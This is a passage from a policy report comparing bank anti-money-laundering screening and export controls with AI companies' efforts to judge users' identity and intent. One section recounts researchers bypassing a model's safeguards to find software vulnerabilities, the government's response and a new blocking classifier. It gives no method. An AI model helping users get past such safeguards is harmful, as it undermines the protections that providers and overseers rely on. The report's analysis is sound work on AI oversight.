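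Even the 88.6% may overstate how much the reports helped, because it includes cash reports, which banks file on honest and dishonest customers alike. Two-thirds of the main subjects had a cash report. FinCEN also counts 2,795 people "tied to" reports who were convicted after FBI investigations in 2025, but it doesn't estimate how many would have been convicted without them. Of the about 1,400 database users who answered a satisfaction survey, 90% said the data helped to identify new leads, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

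Investigators can also ask banks about people they already suspect. In 2025 they gave banks the names of 6,883 people and organisations reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and got back 64,259 positive responses about accounts and transactions. This resembles the link-following that Jonas and Harper preferred for counterterrorism. It requires good records of who holds each account, but the bank doesn't have to guess anyone's purpose.

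### How much criminal money does the system stop?

Customer screening has achieved very little against financial crime, by every available estimate. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries finally confiscate about 1.1% of criminal profits. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the lowest figure, an effect on criminal finances of less than 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol compares the roughly $3 billion recovered each year with an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds and the more than $300 billion that banks and other businesses spend on compliance.

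All of these percentages rely on a guess at the total amount of criminal money, which can't be measured directly. Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated. Takáts cites a 2001 FBI estimate that launderers moved between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion a year worldwide. If that were the right total, $3 billion would be between 0.2% and 0.5% of it. The exact share is therefore very uncertain, but it would reach 1% only if the total were a tenth of what Pol assumes.

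A more serious objection is that seizures are a poor measure of the system's success, because a bank that asks for a passport may deter criminals without anything being seized. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, accept that efficacy is hard to measure but still consider the regime complicated, expensive and apparently far from effective.

The price of laundering gives some idea of how much screening deters criminals. Takáts reports estimates that professional launderers charge their clients 5% to 15% of the amount laundered. A drug dealer would need them less if banks accepted cash without asking questions. If screening accounts for even a tenth of the fee, it costs these criminals 0.5% to 1.5% of the money they launder, which is several times what Pol thinks the authorities recover. But nobody has measured how much of the fee is due to screening. Launderers also hide money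 from tax inspectors and business partners, and many criminals launder their own money.

The system can also act quickly when a victim comes forward. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen money before the thieves move it on. In 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $362.6 million to the programme. Those authorities froze half of that, and $95.5 million had gone back to victims by the end of the year. This is a far better rate than 0.1%, but it covers only cases in which someone has noticed a theft and knows where the money went.

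Pooled reports can reveal patterns that no single bank would see. In August 2026, FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* described indicators drawn from three years of reports, such as transfers along migration routes and senders with no verifiable relationship to the recipient. Money transfer businesses cited the lack of a verifiable relationship in 59% of their reports, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Migrants legitimately sending money home will also fit some of these indicators.

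The banks in the 2018 study spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and employed more than 14,000 people to do that work. If each employee worked 2,000 hours a year, that comes to about 44 hours for every SAR. FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours per SAR, a figure the Bank Policy Institute (2024) has asked it to reconsider. Much of the gap arises because the 44 hours include all the work that precedes a SAR, including reviewing the 24 in 25 alerts that don't lead to one. The larger figure is the better guide for an AI company estimating the cost of screening.

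### The Global Shell Games experiment

Reports and seizures do not show what happens when a criminal approaches a firm, because nobody knows which of the firm's customers are criminals. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes an experiment that solved this problem by using invented customers. Their team sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries.

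Each email asked for a shell company, which has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. They become dangerous when nobody can trace them to their owners, so FATF requires that the authorities be able to identify the owners. In practice, this depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks the customer for proof of identity.

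The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed. Uniform emails would have given the researchers away, so they varied the wording and added spelling mistakes to emails from consultants whose first language was supposedly not English. They assigned the types of email to firms at random, as in a drug trial, so that any consistent difference in the replies must have come from the type of customer.

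In the control emails, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and worked in government procurement, where bribery is common. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which was a warning sign of terrorist financing under international guidelines. Some otherwise ordinary customers offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

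Overall, firms asked for no identity documents at all in 22% of their replies, and did not ask for proper ones in 48%. The table below shows the results outside the main US sample. The last column gives the researchers' "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an offer of an untraceable company.

| Customer | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for some ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | No reply | Firms to approach |
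|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% | 11.3 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% | 18.5 |
| Offered to pay extra | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% | 16.6 |

The apparently corrupt official had the same chance of getting an untraceable company as the consultant from Norway. Firms were more likely to ignore the official's email, but those that answered were less careful. The apparent financier of terrorism would have needed to approach about 18 firms instead of 12, which is not much of an obstacle to someone planning a serious crime.

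A firm may ignore an email because it looks suspicious or because the firm ignores most emails. To find out which, the researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never answered. More than 90% ignored that as well, so most of the silence was not a response to risk.

The experiment is strong evidence about whether firms check identity, and weaker evidence about whether they could recognise a criminal. The risky profiles followed official guidelines, but nearly everyone who fits them is innocent. A firm that treated a Lebanese charity worker like a Norwegian consultant ignored FATF's advice, but didn't necessarily make a worse guess about that person's intent. This doesn't excuse firms that failed to ask for a passport.

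Firms in tax havens screened customers better than firms in developed countries, which the researchers had not expected. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about eight in developed countries. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered one. Several of the places with near-perfect records license and inspect the firms that set up companies, which the United States did not do. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in tax havens. This suggests that identity checks can work when firms are made to carry them out.

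Telling firms about the rules made no clear difference, but mentioning the IRS to US firms cut offers of an untraceable company from 11.1% to 7.6%.

Ten years later, the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger pool of firms. FATF and many governments had tightened the rules in the meantime, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found no improvement. Offers with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two pools of firms differed, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real.

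One of the main reforms of that decade was the public register of company owners. But owners declare themselves on these registers without having to provide proof, and the British register contained an entry for a Jesus Christ, listed as resident in Heaven.

### The experiment with banks

Firms that set up companies are often small and unregulated, so banks, which face fines and inspections, might be expected to screen customers better. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks too, this time with real companies as the customers. They legally incorporated companies around the world, including in tax havens, in countries with a reputation for corruption and in Pakistan, and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts. They varied the amount of business each company claimed to have done, from $500,000 to $30 million, to see whether money would tempt the banks to overlook risk.

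*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a draft of the study, reports that the banks answered 22.7% of more than 15,000 emails. They replied less often and refused more often when the company came from Pakistan, and refused more often when the owner insisted on secrecy. But they did not ask these customers for more proof of identity than others. They tended to simply accept or refuse, although the risk-based approach calls for a closer look at risky customers. The amount of business on offer made no significant difference, which counts against the theory that banks knowingly take on risky customers for profit.

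Before the experiment, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted the results for the researchers, and they expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk than they were. The researchers attribute this to "scripts", standard procedures that large organisations use to stop individual employees from using their own judgement. In 2021, FATF's president at the time similarly complained that most supervisors and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach".

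The researchers called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk in their draft, but the abstract of the published study, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, gives the milder conclusion that banks were moderately responsive, with small effects. Both versions measure only how banks replied to a first enquiry by email. The experiment could not detect whether a bank that asked everyone for the same documents would look harder at the Pakistani company after receiving them.

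The banks' replies also showed that a customer could pass an identity check without revealing who owned the company. About a third of the banks that asked for documents did not say that the documents had to belong to the owner, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an account by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. An employee or agent could therefore have sent their own genuine passport.

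### Crying wolf

Governments can fine banks that miss a launderer. The economist Előd Takáts argues that large fines can make the banks' reports worthless, because banks respond by reporting almost everything and investigators stop paying attention.

In Takáts's model, a bank monitors a transaction and receives a high or low signal of whether it is laundering. A high signal is like a flag from any other screen, and Bayes' rule gives its precision. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. It will be high for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 990 of the 9,900 legal ones, so the chance of laundering after a high signal is 90 in 1,080, or 8.3%. After a low signal, it is 10 in 8,920, or about 0.1%.

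The bank can only report a transaction or not, so investigators see whether there is a report but not everything the bank knows. The government fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. The bank therefore benefits from reporting whenever a report costs less than the expected fine for not reporting. That expected fine is the chance that the transaction is laundering, times the chance that the government would discover it, times the size of the fine.

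Suppose, with invented amounts, that a report costs the bank $100 and the government discovers one in 20 cases of unreported laundering. If the fine is $100,000, the expected fine for not reporting a transaction is about $417 after a high signal and $6 after a low one, so the bank reports only the 1,080 transactions with a high signal. If the fine is $10 million, the expected fine after a low signal rises to about $560, and the bank reports all 10,000 transactions. The reports now include all 100 laundering transactions, up from 90, but only 1% of them involve laundering, down from 8.3%. Because the bank reports every transaction, investigators learn nothing from the reports about which ones are more likely to be laundering.

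Takáts concludes that fines should be lower, but not zero, since a bank that faced no fine would not monitor anything. The government could also charge banks a small fee for each report to discourage them from reporting innocent people. The model implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will put more effort into investigating a more harmful crime, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught, and a bigger fine as well would push the bank into reporting everything.

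US experience up to the mid-2000s fitted the model. Fines and reports rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Banks even reported Bob Dole, a former Republican presidential candidate, by mistake. Fines have since grown much larger. Takáts lists penalties of $24 million to $50 million, whereas FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion on three businesses in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of SARs has also kept rising, but so has the number of transactions banks handle, so the totals alone don't show whether banks are reporting too much.

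Evidence from Italy is less favourable to Takáts's theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, as the theory predicts, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can apparently produce useful reports as well as low-quality ones, at least when it includes inspections of how a bank works and not only fines for suspicious transactions it failed to report.

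### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

*The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law* (Moiseienko, 2025) describes a "near-universal lack of confidence" in the anti-money laundering system among practitioners, policymakers and scholars. The US government has responded by loosening the rules. In its review of 2025, FinCEN credits deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

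In March 2025, the US Treasury stopped requiring US companies to report their owners to a new federal register. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, this left banks without the information they had been promised. The change also removed a check on identity, the part of the system that Global Shell Games had found to work where governments enforced it.

A further proposal would let banks concentrate on the threats they consider most urgent. Two banking associations, the Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House Association, welcomed it in June 2026, arguing in *A More Effective AML Regime Puts Flexibility First* (2026) that "banks know their customers and their risk profiles better than regulators". The experiment with banks gives some reason to doubt this, since banks made little use of the discretion they already had. The associations could reply that inspectors had taught banks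 to follow checklists, and that banks would use their judgement if inspectors let them, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment under looser rules.

Raising the reporting thresholds would be a simpler reform. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2020 that doubling them would have cut the number of cash reports filed in 2018 by 65% and suspicious activity reports (SARs) by 21%. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose information. Their objection makes sense if the reports are mainly records to consult once they have a suspect, because nobody can know in advance whose deposits will matter.

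### What carries over to AI

AI companies, like banks, can expect to find it easier to establish who a customer is than what the customer intends. A company can usually identify its customer if it is willing to ask for documents and check that they belong to the person who will use the account. Banks have had much less success at working out what customers intend, even with decades of practice and thousands of staff. If governments required AI companies to report suspicious users and punished only missed reports, they would recreate the incentives in Takáts's model.

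Banks have some advantages over AI companies. Each transfer leaves a record at both ends, so investigators can follow money from bank to bank. US law also lets banks share information with each other about suspected laundering, and more than 65,000 SARs in 2025 mentioned such sharing. When someone uses models from two AI companies, each company has only part of the record, and the companies share nothing that would connect the parts.

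A bank can add up ten deposits of $2,000 and see that they pass a $10,000 threshold, because money has a common unit. An AI company that suspects a user of splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking requests cannot do the same, because there is no unit for adding up the danger of ten chemistry questions. But the company can learn more about a user's plans from reading a long conversation than a bank can from a transaction record, which shows little more than an amount, a date and two names.

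The largest difference between screening bank customers and screening AI users is timing. Laundering usually follows a crime, so there may already be a victim, a suspect or missing money. A bank's records are then useful even if its guesses about customers are poor, and money from a frozen transfer can go back to its owner. An AI company that hopes to prevent an attack has to act before there is anything to investigate, and it cannot take back an answer a user has already read.

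Screening for terrorist financing is the part of banks' work most like screening AI users for intent, since the money may be legal and the crime has not yet happened. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) and cash reports also seem to contribute least there. In 2025, they were linked to 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations, compared with 38.8% for complex financial crime and 47.6% for organised drug crime. This may be partly because terrorism needs so little money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000, which the hijackers' backers moved through a financial system that handles trillions.

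## What have export controls shown about judging who the buyer is?

Export controls are closer to an AI company's problem than most of banking is, because officials and sellers judge a buyer before any harm has happened. These laws require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many of these items are dual use. The same accurate pressure sensor can control a process in a drug factory or in a plant that enriches uranium for bombs, so officials have to decide whether they believe the buyer.

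### Lists, licences and catch-all rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US controls on dual-use items. Its control list describes items by technical thresholds, such as a sensor's accuracy. The maker of a sensor above the threshold needs a licence to sell it to many countries. The maker names the buyer, the final user and the purpose in the application, and officials from several departments review them. BIS handled about 38,000 applications in the 2023 fiscal year.

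BIS also lists foreign companies and people that sellers may not supply without a licence, and it usually refuses to grant one. Sellers can easily check a name against this list, but the list can't include a company that nobody has caught yet or one registered last week.

Neither list helps when the sensor is just below the threshold and the buyer is unknown. Catch-all rules cover such sales by requiring a licence for any item, listed or not, if the seller knows it is going to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to certain military users. A seller counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the item is going to one of these, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts.

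The government can also give the seller this knowledge. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for specific sales, often because of something officials have learned about the customer. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the letter is confidential. Such letters often precede public restrictions on the same customer, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. According to *License to Model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, BIS is using the letters more and sent some to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

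### Red flags

Most sellers never get a letter and must judge their customers themselves. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "Know Your Customer" guidance, advises them to look for "red flags", which are signs that a buyer may not be telling the truth. One is an order that doesn't suit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering a sophisticated computer. Others are that the buyer knows little about the product but still wants it, turns down the usual installation and training, offers cash for something customers normally finance, or gives a shipping agent as the final destination.

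A seller who notices a red flag has to ask about it, and should hold the sale or consult BIS if the answers don't resolve it. If there are no red flags, the seller generally has no duty to verify what the customer says. Sellers may not "self-blind", for example by telling staff to discourage customers from explaining what they want a product for.

Red flags are behavioural signals, and they work best when the seller knows the trade. Someone who has sold sensors to drug factories for years knows what such a factory orders and what its engineers ask about. A buyer with a false story has to get all of this right, which a buyer who is an engineer can do. An honest start-up may also raise several red flags because it has no track record and an unusual product.

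In Takáts's model, fines for missed launderers lead banks to report almost everyone. The knowledge standard may instead lead exporters to ask fewer questions, because they are liable for what they know. The rule against self-blinding is meant to prevent this, but prosecutors have to prove that a company avoided the truth on purpose.

### End-user checks

Officials can also visit the buyer in an end-user check, either before BIS grants a licence or after delivery. The officer checks whether the company exists and whether its premises and staff fit the business it described. After delivery, the officer also checks whether the item is where it should be and is being used as promised. A company that exists only to receive goods will struggle to show the officer a working factory. The check becomes less useful after the visit, because the buyer can then resell the item.

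BIS completed about 1,500 of these checks in fiscal year 2023, roughly one for every 25 licence applications, though many of the checks concerned goods that needed no licence. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Officers also need the host government's cooperation. After long delays in China, where the commerce ministry arranges the visits, BIS announced in 2022 that it would restrict companies whose governments kept preventing checks.

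Congress raised the bureau's budget to about $235 million for 2026, but sellers are getting less help judging who their buyers are. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds the bureau putting more effort into enforcement and engaging less with industry.

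### What happened when investigators posed as buyers

GAO, the US government's auditor, tested these controls and reported in 2009 that its investigators had used a fictitious company and invented identities to buy 12 sensitive military and dual-use items from American manufacturers and distributors. The purchases included night-vision scopes that US soldiers were using at the time, and components that could go into nuclear weapons and guided missiles. The investigators also sent harmless dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for illegal buyers, and nobody stopped the parcels.

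The sellers had mostly obeyed the law. Export controls apply when an item leaves the country or when someone passes technical knowledge to a foreigner, and few rules restricted sales of these items within the United States. Sellers therefore had little obligation to find out who the company was, and nobody was checking the items by the time they reached the border.

GAO's tests of radioactive-materials licences tell us more about what makes a check work, because investigators tested the licensing process before and after a reform. These licences are not export controls, but issuing them also involves judging who the buyer is. Many industrial gauges contain a little radioactive material, and a larger quantity could go into a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it.

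In 2007, investigators applied for licences on behalf of two companies that existed only on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, granted one within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators then found suppliers willing to sell them far more radioactive material than the licence allowed. They sent the other application to Maryland, which issues its own licences, but withdrew it when state officials said they would visit first.

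The NRC then introduced visits to applicants it did not know. GAO tried again with three fictitious companies and published the results in 2016. Officials visited all three and refused two. They licensed the third because an official accepted its assurances about security measures it would take later. The investigators again arranged to buy a more dangerous quantity than the licence was supposed to permit.

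Five applications are too few to estimate how often visits work. The visits probably helped because premises, equipment and staff are expensive to fake, while anyone can write a convincing application. Similarly, with anonymous companies, places that inspected the firms selling them had much better records. But a real business with a harmful plan could still pass a visit.

GAO found a different weakness in 2022, when its investigators used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two sellers. Neither seller confirmed the licence with the regulator. The regulator's vetting of licence applicants could not have prevented these sales, because the investigators had never applied.

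### The Khan network and Russian weapons

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got around judgements about buyers for almost 30 years. In the 1970s, he took designs for uranium centrifuges from a job in the Netherlands to Pakistan, and Pakistani agents then bought parts from European companies. The control lists of the time covered complete centrifuges but omitted many of the parts. Some suppliers believed the buyers, and others sold despite having reason to doubt them.

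Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya, and Malaysian police accepted the company's explanation that it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The network collapsed after American and British intelligence agencies penetrated it. In October 2003, authorities used the agencies' information to stop a ship carrying the parts to Libya. The decisive evidence came from spying on the sellers, not from a supplier who noticed a red flag.

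Russia's purchases for its war in Ukraine are harder to stop because the parts are small, cheap and widely used. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, at least 80 of which were subject to US export controls. In early 2024, the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions examined about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons and traced 95% of them to companies based in countries that sanction Russia.

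The manufacturers had usually not sold to Russia directly. A chip may pass through several distributors in different countries before it reaches a weapons factory, and the manufacturer may know only the first of them. One careless distributor in the chain can therefore make the check on the final user fail.

### AI chips in China

Advanced AI chips should be easier to control than the chips in a drone because they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, few companies make them, and useful quantities fill large buildings. Yet CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because people outside the trade can see little of it.

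In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of chips. In March 2026, they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, some of which allegedly went on to China. Prosecutors accuse the three of deceiving inspectors who came to check the servers. If true, this is a serious failure of end-user checks, because the servers were large, valuable and already under suspicion.

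The dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is about what a seller knew. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was sending Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry but has announced no charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia points out that Megaspeed was not on any list of barred parties and that BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter about it.

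Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. Huang said in a prepared statement that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. By the end of the day, according to the senior Democrat on one committee, Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China. According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. In CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026), the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accuses Huang of willful blindness, which the knowledge standard forbids.

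Both sides of this argument expose a weakness in catch-all rules. If Nvidia avoided asking, the rules gave it a reason to. If officials suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and did not warn Nvidia, they may have had a good reason, since warning a seller can alert a suspect and ruin an investigation. But Nvidia would still have lacked information that only the government had.

Buyers can also use chips without owning them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were working remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). BIS had issued a rule on 16 November that covers some remote access to computing power in foreign data centres (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule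 brings export control closer to judging the users of a service, which is a task for cloud providers.

### Delay and cost

An export control that some buyers evade can still be worth having if it slows them down or makes them pay more. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found that the prices of controlled goods sent from China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sent elsewhere. Some of that may reflect a shift to better products, but a gap this large suggests that Russia pays suppliers a large premium for the risk they take. The effect on quantity was smaller. The Kyiv study found that Russia's imports of goods important to its weapons were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

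Nuclear programmes have suffered longer delays. Iran bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987 but did not start enriching uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. Libya spent perhaps $100 million with the network and never enriched any uranium. Export controls don't explain all of the delay, because centrifuges are also very difficult to build and run. Libya had the intent and many of the parts but lacked engineers who could make them work. The skill barrier and the controls on materials both hindered the same buyer, and their separate effects are impossible to measure.

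Delay matters most when a buyer needs a steady supply. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of machines, an army at war needs components every month, and a company training large AI models needs tens of thousands of chips. A control that stops half the shipments hurts all three buyers. Someone planning a cyberattack may need an AI model's help for only an afternoon, so a screen that refuses half of that person's attempts achieves very little.

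### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the US government used an export control to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

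Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. Permanent residents were exempt, according to the definition quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

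The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays former White House adviser David Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the bypass was narrow. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in the Amazon report.

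Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone, including Americans. Nationality is a simple fact recorded on passports, but a company that has never collected it can't sort its users by it within a few hours.

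Even a perfect nationality check would have been a poor test of intent, since it would have missed every American criminal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported capabilities gave that concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 10,000 foreign users worked for such services. The order would then have excluded 9,999 people with no connection to them for each person who had one.

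The directive is easier to defend as a temporary substitute for a content filter that officials no longer trusted. If they believed anyone could get past Fable's safeguards, and could not tell who would try, they had reason to cut off as many people as the law allowed until Anthropic fixed the problem. That defence depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

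### How access came back

Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reports that on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials can consider 100 organisations one at a time, but they could not do so for the users of Fable, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

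Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day to users worldwide, including foreign nationals. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The government stopped restricting Fable by who its users were in return for stricter screening of what they asked and a set of promises from Anthropic.

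Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, but Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal.

It is unclear whether the directive was legal. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review considers the counterargument that customers can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, but notes that BIS does not normally count potential access to a technology as a release. An American Fable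 customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

The government has continued to choose who may use new models. In June, at its request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 customers that officials had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for vetting advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing that is voluntary in name only.

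### What makes a buyer possible to judge

Export controls work best when there are few sales. BIS's 38,000 applications a year come to about 150 per working day, which a few hundred specialists can read. A popular AI model gets more requests than that every second. Controlled sales also tend to be large, so a seller can afford to spend $500 looking into a buyer who wants $2 million of servers, but not one who wants a $20 subscription.

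Export licensing officials also have time to investigate a buyer. A licence application can take weeks, during which they can compare it with other records and ask more questions. An AI user expects an answer in seconds, so a provider that waits for an investigation has in effect refused the request.

An officer can inspect physical goods, for example by visiting a factory and counting sensors. GAO's investigators had the most trouble when someone proposed such a visit. A model's advice has no location, so nobody can visit later to see what the user did with it. AI providers do have the advantage that they can watch how a customer uses the service and cut it off at any time, whereas BIS can't switch off a sensor that has reached the wrong factory.

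An AI company can create some of these conditions by offering its most dangerous capabilities only to customers who apply. The 20,000 applicants in the earlier example are about half of BIS's yearly caseload, and the list of Mythos partners was far shorter. With so few customers, a company has time to call an employer or visit an office, but everyone else goes without those capabilities.

State intelligence is the condition a company can't create for itself. Spies exposed Khan's network after the suppliers' own judgement had failed, and no AI company can tap telephones or recruit informants. The government could in principle use an "is informed" letter to share what it knows about a particular user, as it does for particular buyers of chips, but the letter of 12 June named no suspect. The commitments that followed require Anthropic to tell the government about malicious users it finds, but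 neither side has described any duty on the government to tell Anthropic whom it suspects.

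## What do identity and credential checks on AI users establish?

Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the most permissive level of Anthropic's security programme, which lets officials object to a customer they already suspect. Few customers go through such a review. AI companies otherwise judge users by their identity documents, professional records and their own descriptions of their work.

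### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

When OpenAI launched this programme in February 2026, individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. A few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. Both groups still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the company specifically prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission.

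In April OpenAI announced that it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wants to decide who gets access by "clear, objective criteria", such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and to automate these decisions over time. OpenAI doesn't consider it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

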